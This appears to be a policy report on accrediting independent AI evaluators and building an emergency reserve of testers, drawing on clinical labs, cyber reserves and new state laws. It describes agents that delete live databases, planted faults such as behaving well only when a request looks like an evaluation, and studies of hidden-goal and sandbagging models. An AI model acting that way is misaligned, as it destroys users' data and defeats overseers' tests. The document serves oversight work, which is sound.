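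An accreditor then checks laboratories against the standard. Under ISO/IEC 17011, it cannot sell the kind of testing it accredits or advise laboratories on how to pass. NIST, which houses CAISI, already runs an accreditation programme for laboratories that test encryption products and voting machines. NIST therefore has both experienced accreditors and AI testers, though it would have to keep the two groups separate.

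The laboratory applies for accreditation in a defined kind of test, called its scope. In the database case, the scope might be "tests of whether coding agents damage live data, using black-box access". That accreditation would be no evidence that the laboratory can test for help with biological weapons. Since a narrow scope soon goes out of date, accreditors can also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory adapt its methods within a field without applying again. This would matter in an emergency, because the failure will often be one that nobody has tested for.

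Next, assessors visit the laboratory. They watch staff run a test, ask for the evidence behind the figures in an old report of their choosing, and check who could access the models. People who didn't take part in the visit decide whether to accredit it. The laboratory also takes proficiency tests, in which an organizer who already knows the right answers sends every participant the same material.

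After accrediting an evaluator, the accreditor must return at least every two years and reassess the whole scope within five. It can suspend the accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it. Two years is a long time in AI, where an evaluator's methods may stop working on the next model. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, describes in *Schellman CEO* a new certification scheme that retests AI agents every quarter. Evaluators probably need to be checked closer to that often.

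American clinical laboratories go through much the same process under a federal law called CLIA. A laboratory needs a certificate to run anything beyond the simplest tests on patients, and government inspectors or an approved private accreditor visit about every two years. For many kinds of test, it must also pass a proficiency test three times a year, usually by getting at least four of five samples right. If it fails two rounds out of three, it can lose permission to do that test while continuing with others. Staff must handle the samples as they would a patient's, and may not send them to another laboratory or compare answers before the deadline.

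Accreditation has limits, because a competent laboratory can still design a poor test for something new. The laboratories that the FDA allowed to use their own tests in 2020 were certified under CLIA, yet many of those tests had faults in design or validation. The danger is greater in AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that even experts find it notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what they intend.

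### A proficiency test with planted faults

A proficiency test for AI evaluators needs a model whose faults the organizer knows. The organizer could build a database agent on an open model and train several versions of it to misbehave in chosen ways. Each evaluator would get the same five versions, with 20 planted faults among them and one version left clean. The faults should differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might:

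- delete live records whenever a software test fails;
- do the same thing, but only about once in 200 sessions;
- behave well whenever a request looks like part of an evaluation;
- obey a safeguard until a user rewords the request.

Evaluators would work with the access and time they could expect in an incident, perhaps black-box access for three days. They would have to supply instructions for reproducing every fault they report, because any model also has faults that the organizer didn't plant and may not know about. An unexpected report should count as wrong only if the organizer follows the instructions and can't reproduce the fault. If the evaluator says a fault occurs once in 200 sessions, the organizer would need about 600 runs without the fault to count the report as wrong.

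| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Planted faults missed | 4 | 1 |
| Faults wrongly reported | 2 | 19 |
| Share of its reports that are correct | 89% | 50% |

Laboratory B misses less than Laboratory A, but half of its reports are false positives. Officials deciding whether a suspended agent can return might still prefer Laboratory B if they have time to check 38 reports. If they have only a day, Laboratory A is more useful. A single overall score would hide this difference, so the accreditor should publish the three counts separately.

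A pass means more when the test contains more faults. With five faults, as in a typical round for clinical laboratories, an evaluator that finds half of all faults would find at least four about 19% of the time. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 16, the same evaluator would pass less than 1% of the time, while one that finds 90% of faults would pass about 96% of the time. These figures assume that all faults are equally hard to find, which they wouldn't be, but the advantage of a longer test is large.

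A pass shows only that an evaluator can find faults like the planted ones with the access and time it was given. The evaluator might still miss a fault nobody has imagined, or withhold bad news about a company that pays it. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones if the training that creates them leaves traces.

Participants can also make a special effort for proficiency tests. In 2015, former employees of Theranos, a blood-testing company with a CLIA certificate, told the Wall Street Journal that after the company's own testing device gave results that differed from those of ordinary commercial machines, managers had staff report only the commercial machines' results for proficiency samples. An AI evaluator could similarly assign its best people to the test and its newest recruits to its other work. The organizer can make this harder by disguising some proficiency tests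 as ordinary jobs.

Researchers have already run similar exercises, though not to accredit anyone. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave four teams three days to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. Accreditation should therefore specify a level of access, because the same people may do well with white-box access and badly without it.

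The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse on evaluations than they could, and another team couldn't reliably identify which. A test that skilled government researchers can't pass is no use for choosing between laboratories, but officials can use it to identify which findings they shouldn't accept from anyone yet. Neither experiment measured whether teams that do well on planted faults also do well on natural ones, which is what an accreditor would most want to know.

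Each round also needs new faults, since evaluators would soon learn the old ones. The government could pay outsiders to make the material. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement for testing models, in which Scale AI built 600 chemistry questions with CAISSI and withheld the data so that models couldn't learn the answers in training.

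### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that create parts of a system for accrediting outside evaluators. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside assessors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, designation criteria and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO.

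An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. Once designated, it can accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but the amount can't depend on the result. It also can't depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things, when deciding whether to remove an IVO.

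SB 813 doesn't mention site visits or proficiency tests. The agency could add both when it writes the accreditation criteria, but without them it would judge applicants mostly on their paperwork. Developers can still choose and pay their own assessor, so the act leaves in place much of the conflict of interest that affected credit ratings.

The act doesn't require anyone to use an IVO before developing or running an AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Earlier drafts gave developers a stronger incentive to be audited. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, includes one in which the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable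 care unless the evidence showed otherwise. That would have created plenty of work for certifiers but also given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient one. The final law avoids that problem but makes companies less likely to hire IVOs.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

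The independence rules are more specific than SB 813's. An auditor can't evaluate its own work, such as a safeguard it helped to design. Its staff can't seek a job with the company during the audit, and nobody can audit work they had significant responsibility for at the company in the past 12 months. The audit report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

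Registration still requires much less than accreditation. An auditor submits its contact details, a short description of its services, its operating procedure and any accreditations it holds. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor, but it doesn't have to check anyone's competence beforehand. CLIA is much stricter, because a laboratory that fails proficiency tests can lose permission to test even if no patient complains.

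AB 1405 could also block outside help in an emergency. Checking whether a repaired agent still deletes databases probably wouldn't count as a covered audit. But an unregistered university group couldn't audit whether a company had followed its legally required safety controls, even if officials needed it to, because the act has no exception for emergencies. Registering is mostly paperwork, so the agency could solve this by processing urgent applications within a day.

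The register may be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. The upper figure is about CAISSI's annual spending. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but most university groups could not.

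SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the agency may not finish the criteria until a year later, and the act sets no date for designating the first IVO, so California may well have no IVO if an incident happens in 2027.

### Other audit laws

Illinois has taken the opposite approach to California by requiring audits without first deciding who is qualified to do them. Its SB 315 requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. According to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors must have access to everything they reasonably need and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. But the analysis also quotes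 a letter from business groups opposing AB 1405, who call today's AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" and say it lacks standard procedures. The groups had a reason to stress this, but Illinois developers will still have to choose auditors before anyone has agreed on what a good AI audit looks like.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a law on licensing auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

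A draft bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the Commerce Department's testing centre license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and would require large developers to hire one twice a year. The centre would also evaluate models itself, which conflicts with the principle in ISO/IEC 17011 that accreditors shouldn't do the work they accredit. A centre with both jobs could keep a capable competitor out. It could also set criteria that only laboratories using its own methods can meet, and every evaluator would then share its mistakes.

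| Law or agreement | Who must have an audit | Who decides which auditors qualify | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Enacted, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Auditors qualify by registering, and the agency can remove them | Enacted, with registration required from 1 January 2029 |
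| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year | The developer, subject to general auditing standards | Enacted |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Not yet decided | Study under way |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Large developers, twice a year | The Commerce Department's testing centre | Discussion draft |
| September accord | The six companies that signed it | The companies | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

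Much like California's governor, OpenAI said in a blog post that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, CIO Dive reported.

### Who counts as independent under the September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to put in place internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

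In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who can do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company would gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is easy to check against some likely candidates. METR has tested models at four of the six companies, but it used OpenAI's computing power for its Hugging Face investigation. Scale AI has experience with CAISSI, but Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. A large accounting firm knows how to check internal controls, but it might have few people who can attack a safeguard, and it might earn far more from other work for the developer than from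 the assessment.

SB 813's rules would require an agency to decide whether METR's use of a developer's computers amounts to operational dependence, and Scale would probably have trouble qualifying to assess Meta under them. The accord leaves these judgments to each company.

The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether a company's controls are working, which it could do largely from records, without running a model. It might confirm that staff tested every release on schedule and still be unable to reproduce a dangerous behaviour. When an incident began, it would at least have a contract, a security clearance from the company and some knowledge of its systems. The accord would add more emergency capacity if each company chose an auditor that can also test models, or hired a technical evaluator as well.

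### Two proposals from the Federation of American Scientists

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and stop developers from choosing the evaluators they pay. Developers that joined would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would use the money to choose and pay the auditor for each audit. An auditor could then give a developer bad news without risking its next contract, much as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

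Joining the clearinghouse would be optional, so a developer could leave if it disliked its assigned auditors. To keep developers in, the government could require membership for federal contracts, or Illinois could accept only auditors the clearinghouse assigned. The clearinghouse could also become a single point of failure, because no audit would begin until it assigned someone. It could reduce that risk by assigning every developer a main auditor and a reserve at the start of each year.

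Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals, which the California committee's analysis quotes, similarly include licensing evaluators and pooling their funding so that no evaluator depends on one developer.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres as independent assessors for the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside check. The research centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for a government sponsor. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

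The centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements limit work for anyone else, so they depend on the department for money rather than on developers. That could make it awkward for them to fault a test the department designed or a model it wants to use.

Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost to ordinary reviews. But in an emergency, the extra laboratory could save time because it would already have the classified test and people cleared to use it. It would also end the clearest monopoly in American AI evaluation without making the test public. The clearinghouse alone wouldn't end that monopoly, since ordinary auditors have no security clearance, so the two proposals would work better together.

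### When accreditation becomes the bottleneck

Accrediting outside evaluators can take years, as the EU found with medical devices. After the breast implant scandal, it made every device certifier, called a notified body, apply again under stricter rules. Applications opened in November 2017, and the first body qualified in January 2019. When the new rules for devices took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified, compared with roughly 80 under the old rules a decade earlier.

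By October 2022 there were still only 36 notified bodies. According to the European Commission, they had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. About 17,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire between January and May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. Hospitals risked losing devices that had nothing wrong with them. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and 2028 for others.

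The stricter rules had a good purpose, but the EU set the deadline for new device certificates without knowing how many bodies would be ready to issue them. Some of the delay also came from manufacturers that applied late or sent incomplete files. Illinois could face similar delays on a smaller scale if few auditors meet whatever standard emerges.

FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, was delayed at a different stage. A company that wants to sell a cloud service to federal agencies normally hires one of about 40 accredited private assessors, and the government then reviews the assessor's report. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, said in 2025 that this final review had been taking more than a year. It cut the wait to about five weeks that year and authorized more than twice as many services as the year before, mainly by simplifying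 its own review. Having 40 assessors had done little good while their reports waited for government review. Liu cites FedRAMP as a model for leaving the final decision to agencies. An AI scheme that copies it would need enough government reviewers as well as assessors.

Accreditation is harder in AI because an accreditor would have to draw its experts from the same few people who run evaluations. If it could assess six laboratories a year and 30 applied at once, the last would wait five years. Sending two of these specialists on every site visit would also reduce the evaluation capacity that accreditation is supposed to increase.

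### Provisional accreditation and mutual recognition

An accreditor can let a laboratory start work before finishing its checks. Under CLIA, for example, a new clinical laboratory that wants to run complex tests gets a registration certificate, which lets it begin before its first inspection and lasts no more than two years.

For AI evaluators, the provisional stage could be shorter and depend on a proficiency test. A laboratory that passed a three-day test with planted faults, declared its financial ties and met basic security requirements might get six months' permission to run only that kind of test. Officials could accept its result when a fully accredited laboratory agreed with it, as under the two-of-three rule. The laboratory would lose its permission if it missed a site visit or failed another proficiency test. Requiring less would risk repeating the problems with antibody tests in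 2020.

Provisional evaluators shouldn't receive the most dangerous material. An accreditor can test in a few days whether an evaluator can find faults, but needs longer to check whether the evaluator can protect an unreleased model from theft. Evaluators should pass the full assessment before they do work that involves white-box access or classified tests.

Under mutual recognition, one accreditor accepts another's decisions, so a laboratory doesn't have to be accredited again in every state or country. Accreditors in roughly 100 countries already do this for ordinary testing laboratories, after inspecting each other's work. SB 813 has a modest version, in which California's agency should, where practicable, accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. An audit for Illinois could therefore count in California too.

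Regulators need time to build this kind of trust. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but hardly used the agreement until they revised it in 2017. The FDA didn't finish assessing every EU member state's inspectorate until July 2019. Officials can't negotiate a similar agreement in the middle of an incident.

Mutual recognition also lets one weak accreditor affect every jurisdiction that recognizes it. One German certifier's approval let PIP sell its breast implants across Europe. A state or country can protect itself by requiring foreign evaluators to pass its own proficiency test before it accepts their accreditation. The test would take days, while a full assessment could take many months.

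## How to bring in outside evaluators when an incident begins

Even a competent, accredited laboratory can't help on the first day of an incident unless it already has a contract, access to the model and enough computing power. Cybersecurity and public health agencies have dealt with the same problem for years, and a reserve of AI evaluators could adopt many of their practices.

### Reserves in cybersecurity and public health

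The EU Cybersecurity Reserve lets governments call on private companies for help with a serious cyberattack. Under the European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, a national authority sends a request that describes who is affected, how far the damage could spread, what help it needs and what it has already tried. The authority must get an answer within 48 hours. If several countries ask at once, priority depends partly on the severity of each attack, the importance of the organization under attack and the risk to other countries.

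Poireault (2026), in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, counts 47 companies in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, all of which had to pass a check on who controls them. The EU pays in advance, with €36 million from its Digital Europe Programme, according to the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). If a country doesn't need the help it has reserved, the company can provide exercises or training instead.

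The Reserve has a short record. The *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the Reserve, lists four incidents that received outside support in 2025. For three of them, the support came under an older programme that the Reserve has since replaced. Users rated this support 5 out of 5, but four incidents are a very small sample.

The EU first deployed the Reserve before Moldova's elections in September 2025. Pup reports in *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova's 2025 Elections* that an attack on election day still led the authorities to block a web-hosting platform, which took about 4,000 sites offline. It's hard to know whether the damage would have been worse without the Reserve. ENISA had to use an exceptional purchasing procedure to help Moldova at all, because the normal time limits and ownership checks would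 have taken too long.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) certifies incident response companies at two levels, but victims must hire them themselves. At the lower level, the *Cyber Incident Response Technical Standard (Standard Level)* (2023) requires companies to keep a telephone line open day and night and have staff who can set out on the next working day. At the higher level, meant for more sophisticated attacks, the *Assured Cyber Incident Response Scheme Enhanced Level Scheme Standard* (2024) sets a maximum response time of one hour and requires staff to be travelling within one working day. Neither standard includes figures on how often companies meet these requirements.

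The British arrangement costs the government little. Companies pay £1,100 plus VAT to join the lower level and the same again each year, according to IASME's *Deliver this scheme*. But the victim, as the customer, decides what the company investigates and can ignore its advice. In an AI incident, the customer might be the developer whose model caused the harm. The developer would then control the investigation, much as OpenAI set the terms for METR and Redwood Research.

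The US Laboratory Response Network is a group of mostly public laboratories that the CDC set up in 1999 with the FBI and the public laboratories' association. Federal preparedness grants pay for much of its work. When mpox reached the United States in May 2022, 69 of its laboratories could already test about 6,000 specimens a week, according to *Epidemiologic Features of the Monkeypox Outbreak and the Public Health Response*. Unlike with COVID-19, they already had an FDA-cleared test, because the government had prepared for a smallpox attack and the same test detects related viruses.

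The network was fast but small. Five commercial companies began testing in July, about two months after the first case, and raised national capacity to 80,000 specimens a week. *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* argues that such arrangements took a long time to set up during both COVID-19 and mpox, and that the government had not made them permanent.

| Reserve | Who pays | How fast help must arrive | Record |
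|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | The EU, in advance | Answer to a request within 48 hours | One incident in 2025, plus three under the older programme |
| UK approved providers | The victim | Reply within one hour and travel within one working day at the higher level | No figures in the standards |
| US Laboratory Response Network | Largely federal grants | No wait if laboratories already have the test | Tested for mpox from the start, but needed commercial help within two months |

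### The steps in order

An AI reserve could use advance payment, as the EU does, and set up tests beforehand, as the American network does. The public body would still make the final decision.

| Step | Failure it prevents | What stays with the public body |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Officials wait for certainty before asking for help | The decision to restrict a model |
| Automatic trigger | An overloaded or mistaken body keeps others out | The right to reject a result, with written reasons |
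| Standing contracts | Negotiations use up the first days | The choice of evaluators |
| Access and computing power | Teams are free but can't run the model | Any legal power to demand access |
| Security clearances | No outsider can run a classified test | Control over who sees which secrets |
| Legal protection | Evaluators refuse risky work or soften their findings | Responsibility for orders based on the findings |
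| Division of tasks | Every team tests the same model | Priorities |
| Blind repeat tests | One team's mistake decides the case | The choice of who repeats a test |
| Reporting | Officials can't compare the results | The public explanation of the decision |
| Return to normal | Emergency permissions last for years | The closing date |

### Who can activate the reserve

The head of the public testing body and the official who decides on restrictions should each be able to call in outside evaluators, because a director who expects to solve the problem soon may put off asking for help. In February 2020, the CDC spent more than two weeks trying to repair its own COVID-19 test kit.

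Officials should need much less evidence to activate the reserve than to restrict a model, since testing a model doesn't take it off the market. One credible report of harm that could spread might be enough, if public staff can't investigate it in time. Many early reports are wrong, so the reserve could start with two teams that spend a day trying to reproduce the harm. The other teams would join if either team succeeded, or if the two teams couldn't get the right version of the model.

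The EU's 48-hour limit is too long for this purpose. In the database case, waiting two days for permission would use up half the time officials have to decide. A limit of a few hours would be better, with no reply treated as permission.

Officials also have to find out that an incident has happened. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that current state laws would have required a report of the July attack on Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. They want standard rules for reporting incidents that involve models companies use internally, and they want agencies to have enough capacity to verify the reports.

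Victims should therefore also be able to ask outside evaluators for help. Hugging Face could have asked by 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Nobody would have known yet which model to test, but the evaluators could have helped analyse the attack with an AI model that didn't refuse the work.

### Deadlines that bring in more testers

Some activations should be automatic. The reserve should start if the public body has no first result 48 hours after it accepts an urgent case, if the official test fails a basic check, or if three laboratories report the same fault in that test. From then on, results from accredited evaluators would count without further permission.

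Such a rule could have helped in 2020. Three formal reports about the CDC's kit might have arrived within days of the first complaint on 8 February, but the FDA didn't let laboratories drop the faulty component until 26 February. Few laboratories had finished tests of their own by then, so most of the benefit would have come from letting them use the working parts of the kit sooner.

A missed deadline should never clear a model by default. De Mooy's proposal to let developers go ahead after 30 days was meant for routine reviews, and the same rule would be dangerous for a model that officials already suspect. During an incident, a missed deadline would bring in more testers, and any existing restriction would stay in place.

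Someone outside the testing body has to track the deadline, because the body's managers may not hear about problems or may not want to. A duty officer in another department could do this, and could assign the evaluators if the testing body could not. Otherwise, a developer might withhold its model until the deadline passed, hoping to get an evaluator it knew better.

### What has to be ready beforehand

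A standing contract should set the price, the kinds of test and how soon a team must start. The NCSC's one-hour limit seems reasonable for answering the call, and a team that already has access could start testing within a day. The contract should also name the staff, because several governments may call on the same evaluators at once.

Developers could create disabled accounts for the reserve's evaluators in advance. Every few months, each laboratory would enable one and briefly test that it works with the safety filters lifted. Developers should also keep a copy of every model version they have used recently in a form that investigators can run, which investigators couldn't do after the Hugging Face attack. In the United States, all of this would need the developers' agreement unless Congress gave a public body the power to demand access.

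Computing power can be as hard to arrange as access. If twelve teams each used as much computing power as METR's investigators did at OpenAI, the bill would be $4.8 million. Many tests would be far cheaper, but nobody knows beforehand what kind of incident will occur. The reserve should book capacity with at least two cloud companies, so that an outage at one doesn't stop every team's work.

Covino and colleagues recommend that federal agencies have agreements on access to advanced models, as well as secure computing and test environments, so that they can automate research on defences. The reserve could use the same accounts and machines in an emergency.

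Security clearances often take months, so officials have to grant them before an incident. Only a few teams need them, and the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed as assessors would be an obvious choice.

Evaluators also need legal protection. A developer's terms of use may forbid attacks on its safeguards, and a company that loses sales after a bad result may sue. The European Union's rules for the Cybersecurity Reserve require every agreement between a provider and the authority it helps to cover liability, and ENISA prepares templates so that nobody has to draft an agreement during an attack. The rules also free the EU bodies and the users from contractual liability for damage that the services cause to others. That could leave the provider with much of the risk, and a small nonprofit may not be able to insure against it as a large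 security company can. The government should cover AI evaluators' liability for honest mistakes, but not for careless leaks or hidden financial ties.

### Dividing and repeating the tests

Without a coordinator, most laboratories would probably test the best-known model first. The public body should assign each team a model and a question, using criteria like those the EU has for competing requests. One team might reproduce the harm while two others look for it in rival models and a fourth tries to defeat the fix.

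A different team then repeats each important test without knowing the first result. Hiding the model's identity is harder, because models often reveal it in conversation, but hiding the result removes much of the temptation to agree with the first team. The second team should also use a test that different people designed, if one exists.

Every team should also run its test on two versions whose behaviour is already known, one that causes the harm and one that doesn't. Public laboratories caught the CDC's faulty test kit with a check like this. If a test found nothing wrong with a version known to delete databases, the team would know within hours or days that the test didn't work.

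### Results that count before anyone has checked them

In the first weeks of the American mpox outbreak, laboratories could tell that a patient had a virus from the same family as smallpox and mpox, but not which one. A positive result was still enough for doctors to isolate the patient and for health departments to trace contacts. Viruses of this family hadn't spread widely among people in the United States for about 80 years, so during the outbreak one very probably meant mpox. *Clinical Performance and Trends during the First Two Months* explains that the CDC followed up with a test specific to mpox.

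An AI finding is usually less clear, but officials could treat it in a similar way. An accredited evaluator's finding would count provisionally as soon as it arrived, and another team would check it afterwards. A provisional finding of danger should carry more weight than one of safety, because officials can lift an unnecessary restriction a few days later but can't recover a database that a wrongly cleared agent has deleted.

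Officials should therefore normally wait for the repeat test before clearing a suspended model. An exception makes sense when people depend on the model, as they do on the one that dispatches ambulances. Officials could let such a model return on a provisional result if a person confirmed each action. That safeguard stopped all the harm in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

The rules for reversing a provisional result need to be public beforehand:

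- The public body can set it aside at once if the team tested the wrong version, failed the check with known versions or hid a tie to a developer.
- If a repeat test contradicts it, the model's status stays the same until a third team has tested it.
- If nobody has repeated the test within five days, the public body must decide for itself whether to keep the restriction, and publish its reasons.

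A repeat test that finds no failures doesn't always contradict the original. Suppose the first team saw the repaired agent delete live records in 2 of 4,000 sessions, or once in 2,000. A second team that ran 300 sessions would have an 86% chance of seeing no deletions even if the first team's rate was right. It would need about 6,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

When officials reverse a finding, they should restore the service the same day and announce the reversal as prominently as they announced the restriction. The mistake should go on the evaluator's record but shouldn't automatically end its contract, because evaluators who expect to be dropped after one false alarm will keep quiet about dangers they are unsure about.

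### Reporting and the return to normal

Officials can compare results from a dozen laboratories only if the reports have the same format. Each should give the exact version and settings, the level of access, the number of runs and failures, the result of the check with known versions, and anything the team couldn't test. The developer should get the report when the public body does. The developer could correct factual errors and ask for secrets to be removed, but shouldn't be able to delay the report by more than a day.

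Britain's scheme requires too little reporting to serve as a model here. Providers send the NCSC limited information that can't be traced to a particular victim, which is useful for spotting trends but wouldn't help anyone decide about a particular AI system. The EU, by contrast, requires an authority that has used its Reserve to report within two months on what the help achieved and what the authority learned.

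Emergency rules should expire after, say, 14 days unless officials renew them and explain why. The FDA's notification route for COVID-19 tests stayed open for more than a year and a half. When the AI reserve stands down, developers should switch the accounts off again, evaluators should return or delete sensitive data, and the public body should confirm or withdraw every remaining provisional result.

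Officials don't need to keep emergency rules in force while research into the causes continues. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to trace bad behaviour to a developer's training methods, for example by removing part of the training data to see what changes.

### An incident with six models

Suppose six models might share the fault that made the agent delete databases. Each needs a two-day test and a blind repeat of the same length by another team, for a total of 24 team-days. Arranging access takes five days unless the developers agreed to it beforehand.

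| Teams | All models tested once, access arranged late | All models tested once, access agreed beforehand | All tests repeated, access arranged late | All tests repeated, access agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 days | 4 days | 13 days | 8 days |
| 6 | 7 days | 2 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| 12 | 7 days | 2 days | 7 days | 2 days |

With three teams and no advance agreement on access, the repeated tests take 13 days. Adding nine teams cuts that to 7 days, while keeping three teams but agreeing on access beforehand cuts it to 8. Neither measure alone is enough if officials have 4 days. Without advance agreement, even a hundred teams would need 7 days, because they would wait 5 days for access and each test takes 2. With both measures, twelve teams finish in 2 days, and six would just meet the deadline.

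Officials could act sooner by using provisional results. Three teams with access could test all six models once in four days, then repeat the tests over the next four. In the meantime, officials would be acting on unchecked results. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, and all six models are safe, there is a 47% chance that officials restrict at least one of them by mistake. With three teams, the mistake would last four days before the repeat test could reveal it. Six teams would cut that to two days.

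Suppose all the teams share one test, and it has a fault that makes it miss the deletions. Twelve teams finish in two days, and every result, including every blind repeat, shows no deletions. These findings are worthless, but the contracts, accounts and logs can still be used. If the fault is only in the scoring, the teams can rescore their logs within hours. If the test never put the agents in a situation where they might delete anything, someone has to write a better test before the teams can start again. The new runs then take twelve teams another two days, or three teams another eight.

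A faulty test does much less damage if the repeats use a second, separately designed test. Six of the 12 results are then still valid, one for each model. Replacing the other six takes two days with twelve teams or four days with three. The two tests would also give different results for any model that really deletes databases, so officials would know by the second day that something was wrong. Running the faulty test first on a model version known to delete data would have revealed the problem even sooner, for very little money.

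### Paying for evaluators who may not be needed

Not all twelve teams have to be full-time government staff. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, a team of four costs $1.2 million. Suppose the public body employs three teams and needs nine more on standby. Employing those nine permanently would cost $10.8 million a year, which is more than CAISSI's budget. Paying them a retainer of 15% of that amount would cost $1.62 million a year, plus fees for the days they work. The percentage is a guess, since there is no established market for such standby contracts, and laboratories with many other customers might ask for more.

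A retainer is easier to defend if it also pays for useful work in years without an incident. In 2025, ENISA delivered 129 preparedness services, such as security tests and exercises, and set up 16 arrangements for incident response. AI evaluators could use unused hours to build a second version of an important test or check old results. The contract would have to let officials interrupt this work immediately.

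Evaluators can't be paid directly by the developer under investigation, or they would have the same reason for leniency as a credit rating agency. Instead, all large developers could pay into a common fund each year under a fixed formula, and the public body would pay the evaluators from it. If an inquiry later found a company at fault, the government could bill that company for the cost, but the evaluators would already have been paid.

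The fund should also be available without a new vote in Congress. Officials told GAO that the health department's emergency preparedness office gets annual funding for research on pandemic influenza, but needs extra money from Congress for research on other pandemic threats. If AI funding worked the same way, an unfamiliar kind of incident could be over before the money arrived.

Adding outside teams also increases the risk of a leak. Keeping their accounts switched off until an emergency reduces that risk, provided nobody can steal the credentials and activate the accounts. During the incident, each team should have access only to the models it must test, and only cleared teams should handle classified material or the most dangerous attack methods.

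### When the same experts are in several reserves

Twelve laboratories may be able to field far fewer than 12 teams at once if they rely on the same people. Suppose each lists one specialist who knows how to attack a model's safeguards, but the 12 listings name only four different consultants. Only four teams can work at once, so 12 two-day tests take six days, even though the reserve appears large enough to finish them in two.

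Britain has a rule that partly prevents incident response companies from sharing the same experts. At the higher level of its scheme, each company's head consultant must be a permanent employee and can't work for another incident response company, according to the NCSC. The rule doesn't cover the rest of the team. An AI reserve should list everyone with a scarce skill by name and count each person once.

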